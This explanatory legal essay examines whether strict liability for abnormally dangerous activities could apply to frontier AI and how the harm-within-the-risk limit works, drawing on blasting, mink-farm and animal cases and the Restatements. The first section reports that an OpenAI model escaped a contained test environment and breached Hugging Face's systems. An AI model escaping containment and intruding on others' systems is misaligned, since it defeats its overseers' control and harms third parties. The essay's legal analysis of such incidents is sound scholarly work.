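# The harm-within-the-risk limit on strict liability for frontier AI

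## Strict liability for dangerous activities and the case for applying it to AI

Under American tort law, a person who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity, such as blasting rock with dynamite, must pay for the harm it causes even if they took every reasonable precaution. This rule is called strict liability. Several legal scholars have proposed applying it to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind develop. The rule covers only harm that results from the risk that made the activity abnormally dangerous. This limit is important for AI because the same system can cause different kinds of harm, such as by helping someone build a weapon or by giving a patient a wrong diagnosis.

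### Torts, fault and the Restatements

A tort is a wrong for which the injured person can sue in civil court, usually for money. Judges have made most tort law case by case, but legislatures can change it, and each US state has its own version. As van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), tort law applies to new technologies by default. No legislature has to act first, because everyone already has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure others or damage their property.

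Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Suppose a contractor blasts a cutting for a road and a rock goes through a neighbor's roof. To win in negligence, the neighbor has to show what the contractor did wrong, such as using too large a charge or leaving off the heavy mats that hold debris down. If the contractor took reasonable care, the neighbor bears the loss. Strict liability is liability for causing harm even if the defendant took all reasonable care. Under that rule, the neighbor still has to prove that the blast threw the rock and that the rock broke the roof, but the contractor's care is no defense.

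Strict liability for dangerous activities goes back to an English case, *Rylands v. Fletcher*, which the House of Lords decided in 1868 after water from a mill owner's reservoir flooded a neighbor's mine. The judges held that someone who keeps something likely to cause harm if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". American courts adopted the principle unevenly and over time came to apply it to activities such as blasting and storing explosives.

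Lawyers look for the modern rule in the Restatements, which are summaries of common law rules by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practicing lawyers. Courts often adopt these rules but need not follow them. Two editions give different tests for abnormal danger: the Restatement (Second) of Torts, whose relevant volume dates from 1977, and the Restatement (Third), whose volume on physical and emotional harm dates from 2010. A state's courts may use either test or neither.

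### Two tests for abnormal danger

Section 520 of the Second Restatement lists six factors for a court to weigh:

- how high the risk of harm to people, land or belongings is;
- how great the harm is likely to be if it comes;
- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk;
- how far the activity is from being a matter of common usage;
- whether the activity is inappropriate to the place where the defendant carries it on;
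- how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

No single factor decides whether strict liability applies, and a court need not find all six. Nearly all of them favor strict liability for blasting in a town. Flying rock can kill, even an expert cannot be sure where every fragment will land, few people blast, and the neighbors live close by. The contractor's best argument against strict liability is the value of the road. The case for strict liability would be weaker in a desert, because far fewer people would be within range.

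Section 20 of the Third Restatement replaces this weighing with two conditions, both of which the plaintiff must meet. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved uses reasonable care, and it must not be one of common usage. Blasting satisfies both. Simons (2009), in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability*, welcomes the change from what he calls a "spongy and indeterminate" test and notes that the Institute deliberately dropped the activity's value as a factor. This makes a large difference for AI, because a developer could ask a court under § 520 to weigh the medical advice and scientific work its models make possible, while under § 20 those benefits would not count directly.

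Simons draws on the comments to the Third Restatement for six reasons to hold even a careful blaster liable, some economic and some about fairness. One is that an explosion can destroy the evidence of the blaster's carelessness, so that a negligence suit fails when it ought to succeed. Simons thinks this reason is weak, since courts have other ways to ease a plaintiff's burden of proof. Another is that juries can judge whether a charge was too large, but are poorly placed to judge whether the contractor should have blasted there at all, or so often. Strict liability gives the contractor a reason to consider this, because the contractor must pay for all the damage.

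The main fairness argument in the comments is reciprocity. Nearly everyone who bears the risk of other people's driving also drives, and so imposes a similar risk on them. A blaster's neighbors impose no comparable risk on the blaster. Reciprocity is the main reason common usage takes an activity out of the class, however many people the activity kills.

### What frontier developers do, and why it might qualify

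*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan 2026) describes a frontier developer's work in enough detail to compare it with blasting. The developer first trains a mathematical model on an enormous quantity of text, adjusting a vast number of values, called weights, until the model predicts text well. It then improves the model's abilities through further training, including reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behavior. The resulting model is largely opaque, even to its makers, because nobody wrote its behavior line by line the way programmers write ordinary software.

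The company may next use the model internally, especially for AI research and for testing other models. It can then release the model to outsiders by selling access while keeping the weights on its own servers, by giving access only to chosen customers, or by publishing the weights so that anyone can download and modify them.

Harm can begin at any of these stages. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a contained test environment and hacked into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) reports that OpenAI took nearly a week to realize it was responsible, and that the known breaches soon numbered at least four. ("Ultrahazardous" is the older word for abnormally dangerous.) The stolen data were fairly harmless, mostly answers to a test of hacking skill. A month before the escape, according to Ramakrishnan,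 OpenAI had reported that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

Advocates of strict liability argue that AI meets these tests. Porcaro notes that, by developers' own account, models are getting steadily better at breaking into computer systems, and guardrails are possible but will always be imperfect. Some risk to digital infrastructure therefore remains after every precaution, as it does with dynamite. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, relies more on developers' ignorance. AI's creators have acknowledged that they do not know what their technology can do, for good or ill, and Henson takes this as a reason to spare victims from having to prove fault. Deven Desai, a professor of business law, writes in *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (Factkeepers, 2026) that AI programs "likely fit"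 the standard. The best case, in Desai's view, is a model that escapes from an isolated test environment. This closely resembles the escape of water from the reservoir in *Rylands*. Desai adds that the industry's own warnings would help a plaintiff, and cites the risk pages of Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public.

Van der Merwe and colleagues are more guarded, writing that frontier development "could conceivably qualify" as abnormally dangerous because only a few firms do it and the risks may prove unusually large, but that courts are generally slow to add activities to that category. Supporters of strict liability also disagree about whether the danger lies in particular abilities, in developers' weak control over their models, or in advanced AI as a whole.

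### The common-usage objection

The main doubt about applying strict liability to frontier AI is whether frontier AI will stay uncommon. Common usage is only one of six factors under § 520, so a court could find an activity fairly common and still hold it abnormally dangerous, but under § 20 common usage rules strict liability out. Ramakrishnan expects more developers, in the United States and abroad, to learn to build models with dangerous capabilities, and concludes that developing even highly dangerous models will become harder to fit within the definition of an abnormally dangerous activity. One piece of evidence is an April 2026 forecast by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that other companies would soon match Anthropic's newest model, which had powerful hacking abilities, and that open-source models from China would do so within a year and a half.

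The strength of this objection depends on how a court defines the activity and whose use it counts. The Second Restatement treats blasting as uncommon, even though it is routine on building sites, because only a small share of the population does it. By that measure, training dangerous models would still be uncommon if five hundred companies did it. But under the Third Restatement's comments, transmitting electricity is in common usage even if a single company runs all the wires in a town, because almost every home is connected to them. A chatbot that much of the public uses every day looks more like the electric grid than like blasting.

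The objection is therefore strong against a widely used, released model and much weaker against one that a company trains and runs only for itself. Desai draws a similar line, calling common usage a "hitch" but saying that lawyers could make a strong case against a rogue system that most people cannot get. Models with published weights are harder to classify. Once anyone can download a model that breaks into computer systems, that capability may well be common, partly because of the releases a plaintiff would want to complain about.

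Strict liability is also hard to apply to the release of model weights, because courts have generally applied the doctrine to people who use dangerous things and refused to extend it to those who make or sell them. Guns are the standard example. On this view, the danger comes from improper use, so selling a gun is not an abnormally dangerous activity. A developer that releases its weights to strangers can argue that it is in the gun dealer's position, but that argument does not cover its own training runs and internal tests. For those, the obstacle is more likely to be the kind of loss. A theft of data may involve neither injury nor property damage, the risks by which, as Porcaro concedes, courts have traditionally identified abnormally dangerous activities.

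### Where the courts stand

As of early December 2026, no court was known to have ruled on whether developing, using or releasing AI is an abnormally dangerous activity. Ramakrishnan thinks ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. Porcaro wrote in July 2026 that someone would eventually argue in court that AI is abnormally dangerous.

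Most AI cases that involve "strict liability" concern strict *product* liability, which is a different doctrine from strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. Strict product liability makes a commercial seller pay for harm from a defective product. The plaintiff has to show a defect, such as a bad design or a missing warning, whereas a plaintiff hit by rock from blasting does not. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let a mother's suit over her son's suicide go forward. According to McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), the court treated the chatbot as a product because her complaint concerned defects in its design. The parties later agreed to settle. The complaint in *Kristie Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a death case in San Francisco, has seven claims, including strict product liability and negligence, but none for an abnormally dangerous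 activity.

Even the lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach, the incident so far most like an escaping reservoir, does not rest on strict liability for dangerous activities. A public interest law group sued OpenAI on September 29, 2026, as Lotz reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026). The complaint rests on California's computer crime statute, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It also cites a new state law that stops a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously, which removes one defense without making liability strict. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Four nonprofits are seeking to halt advanced AI development at five companies in a broader case, but it dates only from November 12, as Hetzscholdt notes in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google,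 Meta, and SpaceX* (2026).

The American Law Institute has a project on civil liability for AI. Its Reporter, the scholar in charge of the drafting, is Mark Geistfeld, whose recent article, *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (2026), is about product liability. Whatever the Institute produces will not bind state courts, and neither will rulings from other states.

Even if a court held that frontier AI is abnormally dangerous, the developer would be strictly liable only for harm that results from the risk that led the court to that decision. A victim of any other harm would have to prove negligence or find another claim.

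## The mink-farm cases and the rule they apply

Some of the clearest applications of the harm-within-the-risk limit come from lawsuits by mink ranchers. Pregnant or nursing mink panic easily, and nearby blasting can lead them to kill or abandon their young. Between 1942 and 1960, the supreme courts of Utah, Washington and Oregon each refused to hold a blaster strictly liable for such losses, though all three accepted strict liability for flying rock.

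### The blasting on Rattlesnake Ledge

The fullest opinion is the Washington Supreme Court's *Foster v. Preston Mill Co.* (1954). B. W. Foster raised mink near North Bend, Washington. In May 1951 the Preston Mill Company, a logging business, began blasting a road to reach timber, two and a quarter miles from the ranch and about 2,500 feet above it. The company used the customary explosives in the customary way, usually no more than fifty pounds at a time, and blasted twice a day.

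Mink give birth in May, and the mothers are very excitable for the six weeks that the kittens stay with them. A strange noise, smoke or a passing dog can set them running back and forth in their cages, and they often kill their kittens. But they get used to continuous disturbances. Foster's mink lived close to a main highway and two railroads, and tolerated the traffic and trains even in the birth season. According to some testimony, they would also have got used to blasting if it had been regular and continuous.

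The two sides disagreed about how strong the blasts were. The ranch manager described "a tremendous vibration" that rattled the boxes on the cages, and said blasts had twice broken windows. A University of Washington professor, testifying for the company, had set off charges of the same size and found that a sensitive seismometer picked up nothing at comparable distances. The professor thought the blasts could not have broken a window at the ranch, though they would have been audible and could have shaken a lightly supported cage. The company's own shed stood within a thousand feet of the blasting, and none of the windows in its roof and sides broke.

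The manager estimated that the mothers had killed 35 or 40 kittens by the time he went to the company. He did not ask it to stop blasting. The company cut its normal charge from 19 or 20 sticks to 14 and carried on, because a halt of several weeks would have made it lose another logging season and disrupted its mill. Foster sued only for the kittens lost after that conversation. The trial judge awarded $1,953.68, reasoning that the company was strictly liable for further losses of that kind once it knew what its blasting did to the mink. The Supreme Court reversed, and Foster recovered nothing.

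The company's knowledge therefore made no difference to strict liability. Knowing about a harm does not turn it into one of the harms that make blasting abnormally dangerous. Knowledge matters in a negligence suit, where the court asks what a careful person would have done with it. By the same reasoning, an AI developer's warning that its model makes a certain kind of mistake would be useful evidence of negligence, but would not by itself bring the mistake under strict liability.

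### Three grounds for one result

Some states at that time limited a blaster's strict liability to harm from thrown debris, but Washington did not. Its courts had already made contractors pay when an exceptionally large blast shook the ground and ruined a neighbor's well. The court therefore could not reject the claim just because only noise and vibration had reached the ranch.

The Washington Supreme Court asked instead whether the risk of frightening captive wild animals into killing their young is one of the things that make blasting ultrahazardous. It found no decision that said so. Based on the cases and "common experience", the court thought blasting is ultrahazardous because debris may strike people or property, or because shaking ground and air may damage them directly. Courts had let people recover when a blast frightened a horse and the horse hurt someone, but those were negligence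 suits. The court found no case holding a blaster strictly liable for what a frightened farm animal did.

They then assumed, for the sake of argument, that fright in domestic animals is part of the danger of blasting. They held that Foster would still lose because the noise and vibration at that distance were moderate, "no more than a usual incident of the ordinary life of the community". They also attributed the loss to the "exceedingly nervous disposition of mink", and held that strict liability does not protect a landowner's extraordinary and unusual use of land.

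The opinion does not separate these three grounds, but they would lead to different results on other facts. If the company had been blasting next door to the ranch, it could not have called the noise an ordinary part of community life. It could not have blamed an unusually sensitive animal if Foster had kept horses. In either case, the company could still have argued that frightened animals are not what makes blasting dangerous, the only ground of the three that depends on identifying the covered risk. A later court that dislikes the result can therefore treat *Foster* as a case about distance, or about mink, and leave the question of covered risk open.

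### Whether the mother mink broke the chain

In the Utah Supreme Court's *Madsen v. East Jordan Irr. Co.* (1942), the defendant could not rely on distance as a defense. The irrigation company was repairing a canal only a hundred yards from the Madsen Mink Farm when it set off explosives on May 5, 1941. According to the complaint, 108 mother mink killed 230 kittens worth $25 each, and the farm sought $5,750. The court decided the case on the complaint alone, so it had to assume these facts were true and decide whether they gave the farm a claim.

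The judges said that if the concussion had killed the kittens directly, the farm could have relied on the rule, then followed in fourteen states, that a blaster is strictly liable for damage from concussion as well as from thrown rock. But the mothers had killed them, and the judges treated this as an independent act that broke the chain of causation between the explosion and the loss. They relied on an 1896 Maine decision about a rider hurt when a quarry blast frightened her horse, and added their own example of an excited horse that runs next door and kicks in the ribs of a neighbor's cow. They concluded that a blaster who has taken care is liable only for the ordinary results of an explosion, such as shock, air vibrations and missiles, which are "physical as distinguished from mental in character".

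The judges then addressed an old English case in which one man threw a lighted firework and others, to protect themselves, threw it on until it injured someone. The first man was liable despite the others' throws. The Utah court distinguished the case, reasoning that people can be expected to save themselves by instinct, whereas a mink that kills its kittens shows only "a peculiarity of disposition" that nobody would anticipate.

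This is the weakest part of the opinion. The farm had alleged that all mink are like this by nature, and 108 mothers doing the same thing on the same day is hardly a freak event. Anyone who knew about mink could have foreseen it. Justice Wolfe, who agreed with the result, avoided the difficulty by relying on the old forms of action. He wrote that when an animal's reaction is not purely automatic, the victim must allege negligence, and that a court needs to ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm only in such a case.

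*Madsen* and *Foster* reached the same result for mink by different reasoning. Under *Madsen*, the chain of causation was broken because another creature acted between the explosion and the loss. *Foster* instead asks whether the harm falls outside the covered risk, so another's act matters only if it shows that the loss came from a risk other than the one that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. The difference would be large for AI misuse, where a person's choice to do harm always comes between the developer's conduct and the victim's injury.

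The Oregon Supreme Court's *Gronn et ux v. Rogers Construction, Inc.* (1960) relies on the covered risk alone. The mink ranch was about a third of a mile from a quarry where a highway contractor was blasting, and the owners sought damages for stillborn and stunted kittens and for adults that had become useless for breeding. They did not claim that the force of any explosion had harmed a mink directly. The court said this was "clearly not" the type of risk that made the contractor's conduct extra hazardous, because the law classes blasting as ultrahazardous for the physical damage an explosion can do, not for its "psychological" effect on people or animals. The court quoted *Madsen* with approval but left out its point about the broken chain of causation, and on strict liability it did not rely on distance or on the sensitivity of mink. It also drew the line more broadly than the Washington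 court had needed to, by including people.

### The wording of the limit in the three Restatements

Justice Blackburn's statement of the English rule in *Rylands*, the reservoir case, made the defendant answerable for all the damage that is "the natural consequence" of the escape. The American Law Institute's drafters replaced this with a narrower rule in § 519 of the first Restatement (1938), which makes a person who carries on an ultrahazardous activity liable for "harm resulting thereto from that which makes the activity ultrahazardous". The Washington court italicized these words.

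The 1938 section also restricted liability to cases where the defendant should have recognized the victim as likely to be harmed and the harm came from the "unpreventable miscarriage" of the activity. The judges in *Foster* did not discuss miscarriage, although the company could also have argued that there was none, since every blast apparently went off as planned.

The Second Restatement drops both restrictions. Its § 519, which Boston (1999) sets out in full in *Strict Liability for Abnormally Dangerous Activity*, has two parts. The first states the general rule of strict liability, and the second limits it to "the kind of harm, the possibility of which makes the activity abnormally dangerous". The 1964 draft used "risk" where the final 1977 text uses "possibility". The drafters endorsed the mink cases in a note to the 1964 draft, as Gillam (1972) points out in *Torts -- Proximate Cause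 in Strict-Liability Cases*.

The Second Restatement also has separate sections for two ideas that the mink opinions had mixed in with the covered risk. Section 524A bars recovery for harm that results from the abnormally sensitive nature of the plaintiff's own activity, which would defeat most mink ranchers whatever the covered risk is. Section 522, on intervening causes, goes against *Madsen*. According to Gillam, it imposes strict liability even when something unforeseeable intervenes between the activity and the harm, and the Institute kept it when William Prosser, who led the drafting, proposed changes. A caveat left undecided whether strict liability applies when a third person deliberately causes the injury.

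Section 29 of the Third Restatement limits liability, in both negligence and strict liability cases, to "those harms that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious" (quoted in Reynolds and Scales, *New Duty and Causation Analysis*, 2010). In a negligence case, these are the risks that a careful person would have guarded against, and for an abnormally dangerous activity, they are the risks that make it abnormally dangerous.

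The change from "kind of harm" to "risks" removes an ambiguity. A mink kitten killed by a rock and one killed by its mother are in one sense the same kind of harm, dead livestock. Under the wording of the Second Restatement, a rancher could argue that blasting plainly threatens livestock and that how the animals died is irrelevant. The courts in *Foster* and *Gronn* instead treated how the harm came about as part of its kind, at least enough to separate physical force from fright. The wording of § 29 makes their approach easier to see because a court applying it looks to the risk that produced the loss, though § 29 does not specify how broadly to describe that risk.

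### Prosser's and Harper's reasons, and an objection

The Washington court drew its reasons for the limit from two scholars. One was Prosser, who had written in his treatise that a dangerous enterprise must pay its way "within reasonable limits", but should not automatically be charged with "every extreme of harm that it may cause". In his view, strict liability has to stop somewhere for the same practical reason that negligence liability does. He also thought that courts confused matters by calling the limit "proximate cause", since usually nobody disputes what caused the harm. Foster's mink would not have killed their kittens without the company's blasting, but the court denied recovery on policy grounds. The Third Restatement later also criticized the term, calling "proximate causation" a poor phrase for limits on the scope of liability, as Garmisa (2021) reports in *Court splits on rescue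 doctrine*.

Prosser's argument shows that there must be a limit, but many other limits, such as a maximum distance or a cap on damages, would also keep liability within reason. A comment to the Second Restatement, which Simons quotes, offers a better argument for this one. It says that a dangerous enterprise must pay for the harm it causes "because of its special, abnormal and dangerous character". If that character is the reason for making even a careful person pay, there is no such reason to make them pay for harm unrelated to it. Simons finds the comment close to tautology because it never explains why abnormality and danger call for strict liability. It does still explain why the liability and its limit should rest on the same risk.

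Harper (1932) had already argued in *Liability Without Fault and Proximate Cause* that people who engage in extra-hazardous conduct are liable only for consequences that "belong to the general class of harms threatened" by it, a passage the Oregon court quoted. The keeper of a vicious wild animal is therefore not strictly liable when a passing horse bolts at the sight of it, because people fear such an animal for its attacks, not its looks. The Washington court also took from Harper the view that strict liability should not protect an unusual use of land.

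Gillam accepts the limit but thinks the courts misapplied it to the mink. Gillam takes its purpose to be sparing a defendant whose accident could have happened just as easily without the dangerous element, as when a truck full of explosives runs into a pedestrian. The ranchers' losses, however, came from the explosions themselves. Gillam argues that a blaster who must pay for valuable houses should also pay for valuable mink, and can insure against either loss just as easily or pass the cost on to customers. Gillam would ask only whether the harm was a foreseeable result of the activity. The Indiana Court of Appeals applied that test in *Galbreath v. Engineering Construction Corp.* (1971), where blasting broke a gas main and the escaping gas later burned a repairman. That test might well have given Foster the whole award, since Foster claimed only for losses after the company knew about the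 mink.

The objection is a good one against *Madsen*, where the explosives went off a hundred yards from the cages, but it is less convincing against *Foster*. Dogs, cats and smoke can set off the same behavior in mink, and diggers and road-building equipment did so in other cases. Foster's mink ignored passing trains but panicked at a distant thud, apparently because it was unfamiliar. By Gillam's own test, then, a good part of the loss could have happened without dynamite. Gillam also concedes that the mink cases might be defensible on a separate ground, that the ranchers' business was abnormally sensitive.

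Few courts since then have had occasion to decide which harms strict liability covers. Boston reviewed roughly a hundred decisions and found that plaintiffs rarely succeed in claims for abnormally dangerous activity, usually because the judge thinks reasonable care can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A court that rejects a claim for that reason never has to decide which harms the liability covers, which may be one reason the few mink-farm opinions are still so influential.

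### Claims that the limit does not block

The Washington Supreme Court wrote that a rancher might well recover for the same kind of loss on a theory other than strict liability, such as trespass or breach of a safety statute.

Its example of trespass was the Washington Supreme Court's *Hamilton v. King County* (1938). The county had the landowner's spoken permission to dig a drainage ditch across a mink farm. The ranchers understood that the ditch would run more than 150 feet from the pens, and they warned the county's workers not to disturb the animals during the birth season. The county dug within five feet of the mink house, got a diesel shovel stuck 35 feet from the pens and blasted out stumps. Only one of nearly seventy mated females raised her kittens. The court held that the county had exceeded its permission, and largely upheld an award of $1,580. Four of the nine judges dissented.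 Justice Blake wrote that people who bring wild animals into a populated area should bear losses from the animals' "temperamental instability". Foster lost on much the same argument sixteen years later. He could not claim trespass, because the mill company never entered the ranch.

A Washington statute required blasters to give notice at certain times of year before working within 1,500 feet of a fur farm. A rancher inside that radius who got no notice might have had a claim, but Foster's ranch was nearly 12,000 feet away. In *Maitland v. Twin City Aviation Corp.* (Wisconsin Supreme Court, 1949), ranchers who had lost mink kittens to a low-flying airplane recovered by showing that it had flown below the legal height.

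Negligence is the most widely available claim. The Washington court cited several suits over horses frightened by blasting, including its own *Klein v. Phelps Lumber Co.* (1913). In *Klein*, a blasting crew told the caretaker of a hunting preserve that a charge had misfired and that he could drive on to his house. The charge went off while he was unloading his wagon, his team bolted, and the wagon knocked him against a barn. He recovered $2,000 because the crew should have warned him. Foster had not alleged negligence and would have struggled to prove it, because the company used normal methods, reduced its charges when it learned of the problem, and would have lost a lot of money by delaying the work, which the ranch never asked it to do.

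The ranchers in *Gronn* also sued in nuisance, which covers unreasonable interference with a neighbor's use of land. The court held that they could not use nuisance to get around the limit, so they had to show that the contractor had harmed them intentionally or negligently. They failed because H. E. Gronn had asked the quarry foreman to put off a large blast until April 1, after the breeding season, and the blast came in the first days of April, with notice and without further objection from Gronn.

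The court compared this with two Canadian cases that ranchers had won. In one, a farmer who knew about the mink next door blasted two tree stumps during the birth season, though the blasting could easily have waited a month. In the other, a highway engineer ordered a crew to stop work near a mink farm after the rancher complained, but the crew carried on by mistake. In both cases the defendant knew about the animals and could have avoided the harm with little trouble.

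The Utah Supreme Court decided *Summit View, Inc. v. W. W. Clyde & Co.* (1965) on the same two facts. A highway contractor had learned on an earlier job how mink react to noise, but still parked and ran its heavy equipment beside the sheds when it could conveniently have put it elsewhere. The court upheld the rancher's award, though it had rejected the Madsen farm's claim because the farm had not alleged negligence.

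## How a court decides what the covered risk is

The outcome under the harm-within-the-risk limit depends on how a court describes the risk. If the risk that makes blasting abnormally dangerous is "harm from blasting", strict liability covers mink kittens that die because an explosion frightened their mother. It does not cover them if the risk is "injury from debris or concussion". Both descriptions are accurate, and the wording of the Restatements does not determine which one a court should use.

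### Wide and narrow descriptions

Courts have described the risk of blasting in at least three ways. The narrowest description covers only thrown debris. Massachusetts, for example, applies strict liability to debris but requires proof of negligence for damage from vibration. In *Dyer v. Maine Drilling & Blasting* (2009), which appears in Open Casebook's *Strict Liability (For Animals and Abnormally Dangerous Activities)*, Maine's highest court surveyed the states and found that at least forty-one had some form of strict liability for blasting. Only two of them clearly limited it to debris. A wider description adds concussion, the shock that an explosion sends through the air and ground.

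The third description comes from *Galbreath*, the Indiana case in which blasting broke a gas main and the escaping gas burned a repairman. The contractor argued that strict liability covers only harm from debris and concussion. The Indiana Court of Appeals could not find an American decision that went further, but it rejected the argument and held a blaster strictly liable for any harm the blasting proximately causes, which in Indiana means any reasonably foreseeable harm. New Mexico's standard jury instruction, in NMOneSource's *13-1627. Explosives; ultrahazardous activities; absolute liability*, similarly makes people who use explosives liable for "any damages proximately caused by that activity".

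The three descriptions would lead to these results:

| Harm | Debris only | Debris or concussion | Any foreseeable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rock goes through a roof | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Vibration cracks a foundation | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Gas from a broken main burns a repairman | Not covered | Doubtful | Covered if the jury finds it foreseeable |
| A frightened mink kills her young | Not covered | Not covered | Probably covered if the blaster knew about the mink |

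Courts have had the same problem with animals. An owner who knows that their domestic animal has a dangerous tendency is strictly liable for harm that results from that tendency, and Gillam collects decisions that define the tendency very narrowly. In *Greeley v. Jameson* (1929), a horse that had bitten people kicked a man and broke his leg. The Massachusetts court refused to hold the owner strictly liable because the man had shown a tendency to bite, not to kick. In 1900 a New York court excused the owner of a horse that had kicked people in the road, because this time it had kicked someone in its stall. In 1961 a federal appeals court ruled that knowing a dog bumps into people does not amount to knowing that it will bite.

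Gillam argues that the owner of an ill-tempered horse should pay whether it bites or kicks. This is convincing if strict liability applies because the horse attacks people, since biting and kicking are both ways of attacking. The same reasoning supports some of the narrower decisions. A boisterous dog that bumps into people may not be aggressive. In a 1968 Kentucky case, a mare that had kicked other horses kicked a person, and the court did not hold its owner strictly liable. A horse can be hostile to other horses but gentle with people. Whether a description of the risk is too narrow therefore depends on why the law treats the animal as dangerous.

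### The sleeping bear and the dynamite truck

The Second Restatement limits strict liability to a "kind of harm", which usually means harm that comes from the feature that makes the activity dangerous, whether it is injury or property damage. In *Luthringer v. Moore* (1948), a fumigator's gas had poisoned a man. The California Supreme Court relied on an earlier case about debris from an oil well, and thought it did not matter that the earlier plaintiff had lost property and this one had lost his health. Gillam gives the example of varnolene, a highly flammable petroleum product. Strict liability covers the loss if leaked varnolene burns a neighbor's lawn, but not if it only turns the grass brown, because ordinary paint could have done the same.

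Simons quotes a comment to § 507 of the Second Restatement that uses a bear as an example. The bear's owner is strictly liable if it mauls or bites someone, even if the bear is tame and the owner has taken every precaution. But if the bear escapes and goes to sleep on a highway on a dark night, and a carefully driven car runs into it, the owner is liable to the motorist only for negligence, such as leaving the cage unlocked. A bear is dangerous because it may attack people, but this one caused an accident by blocking the road, as a sleeping cow would have.

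The usual example for explosives is a truck carrying dynamite. If the cargo explodes, strict liability covers the injuries. If the truck runs over a pedestrian and nothing explodes, the pedestrian has to prove that someone drove or maintained it negligently. The Hawaii Supreme Court's *Beckstrom v. Hawaiian Dredging Co* (1958) uses this example to explain that strict liability for explosives covers only harm from their "ultrahazardous nature". A truck full of paper could have hit the pedestrian just as easily. But if the collision set off the dynamite, strict liability would cover the pedestrian's burns, although it began as an ordinary traffic accident. (Some states would not get as far as this distinction. New Mexico's instruction does not apply to transporting explosives, for which a plaintiff there must rely on negligence or nuisance.)

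Both examples suggest a simple test: would the accident still have happened if the dangerous thing had been replaced with a harmless one of the same size? The test is less clear when the dangerous feature only makes the accident more likely. Suppose the bear got out by breaking a fence that would have held any cow. Its wildness then contributed to the crash, and if wild animals were abnormally dangerous because they are hard to confine, the motorist would have a good argument for strict liability. The Restatement rules this out by limiting the owner's liability to harm that bears are likely to "inflict". Without that limit, the motorist's claim would depend on whether the covered risk is that a bear attacks or that it escapes.

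A harm can also be of the kind that strict liability covers but result from a different risk, as in a 1920 Missouri case that Gillam describes. A vicious dog caught rabies and bit a child, and the court held the owner strictly liable. A bite is the kind of harm that people fear from a vicious dog, but vicious dogs are no more likely than others to catch rabies. If the disease explains the bite, the harm did not result from the risk that made this dog abnormally dangerous. The owner would have a better defense under the Third Restatement's wording than under the Second's.

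### When the harm is expected but the sequence is not

Under section 522 of the Second Restatement, a person who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity remains strictly liable even if the harm came about through the unexpected action of an animal, a force of nature, or another person's innocent, negligent or reckless conduct (vLex, *Section 16.26 Restatement (Second) of Torts § 522*, 2016). The section does not decide whether strict liability also covers harm that others cause deliberately, such as by misusing AI.

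This does not conflict with the harm-within-the-risk limit. Suppose lightning strikes a dynamite store and the explosion injures a neighbor. The lightning may have been very unlikely, but the risk of an explosion is what makes storing dynamite dangerous. The sequence of events matters when it shows that the harm came from some other risk, as with the sleeping bear, but under § 522 it is no defense that the expected danger came about in an unusual way.

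The first Restatement, where the section originated, reasons that people who create an unusual risk for their own purposes should answer for the resulting harm however it comes about. Gillam adds that foreseeability matters in negligence because it is unfair to blame people for failing to guard against something they could not have foreseen. Strict liability does not depend on blame. The law allows blasting on condition that the blaster pays for the damage, whether or not it was foreseeable.

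Gillam nevertheless rejects § 522 because it can treat lawful conduct more harshly than wrongful conduct. A drunk driver is liable only for the foreseeable results of driving drunk, so it seems odd to make a careful blaster, who is doing something useful, pay for unforeseeable ones. The harm-within-the-risk limit only partly answers this objection. A blaster may have to pay when horses bolt at the noise if he was careless, but not if he was careful. Strict liability therefore covers more sequences of events than negligence does, but fewer kinds of harm.

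The alternative can nearly eliminate strict liability. In *Kaufman v. Boston Dye House* (1932), varnolene escaped into a creek and caught fire when someone else's gasoline engine backfired. The Massachusetts court thought this innocent act would relieve the company of strict liability, though it also doubted that varnolene was dangerous enough for strict liability. Gillam objects that fires "do not ordinarily start by themselves", so a company that stores flammable liquid would hardly ever be strictly liable if a stray spark were a defense. In *Galbreath*, a running backhoe had apparently ignited the gas, and the court took a middle position by leaving it to a jury whether something of that sort was foreseeable.

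The sequence of events was much longer in a more recent case, the Washington Court of Appeals' *Schuck v. Beck* (2021). A tank of chlorine had sat for about eighteen years on a Spokane property used partly as a junkyard. In 2015 Tom Reinland, an equipment auctioneer, bought the movable goods there, and a recycler working with him sold the tank to a scrap company. The company's policy was to refuse sealed tanks, but its driver took this one, a crane operator put it into a shearing machine, and a third employee cut it open. The gas killed the crane operator and, according to the complaint, injured another employee, Felix Schuck. Reinland said he had never seen the tank.

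The court dismissed Schuck's general negligence claim against Reinland but gave Schuck judgment on strict liability. Poisoning is the main danger people fear from chlorine, so the harm falls within the risk on any sensible description, even though several people had missed a chance to prevent the accident. The limit would have mattered if the tank had rolled off the truck and crushed someone, because a tank of water could have done that too. The judges found it difficult to decide whether Reinland had engaged in an abnormally dangerous activity at all, and acknowledged that the state's supreme court might disagree with them.

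### How strong the force was and how sensitive the victim was

A court can also include the strength of a force in its description of the risk. The court in *Foster* reasoned in part that the noise and vibration at the mink ranch were no stronger than those of ordinary life. On that reasoning, the covered risk is something like "violent shaking", which excludes harm from gentle shaking even when the cause is not in doubt.

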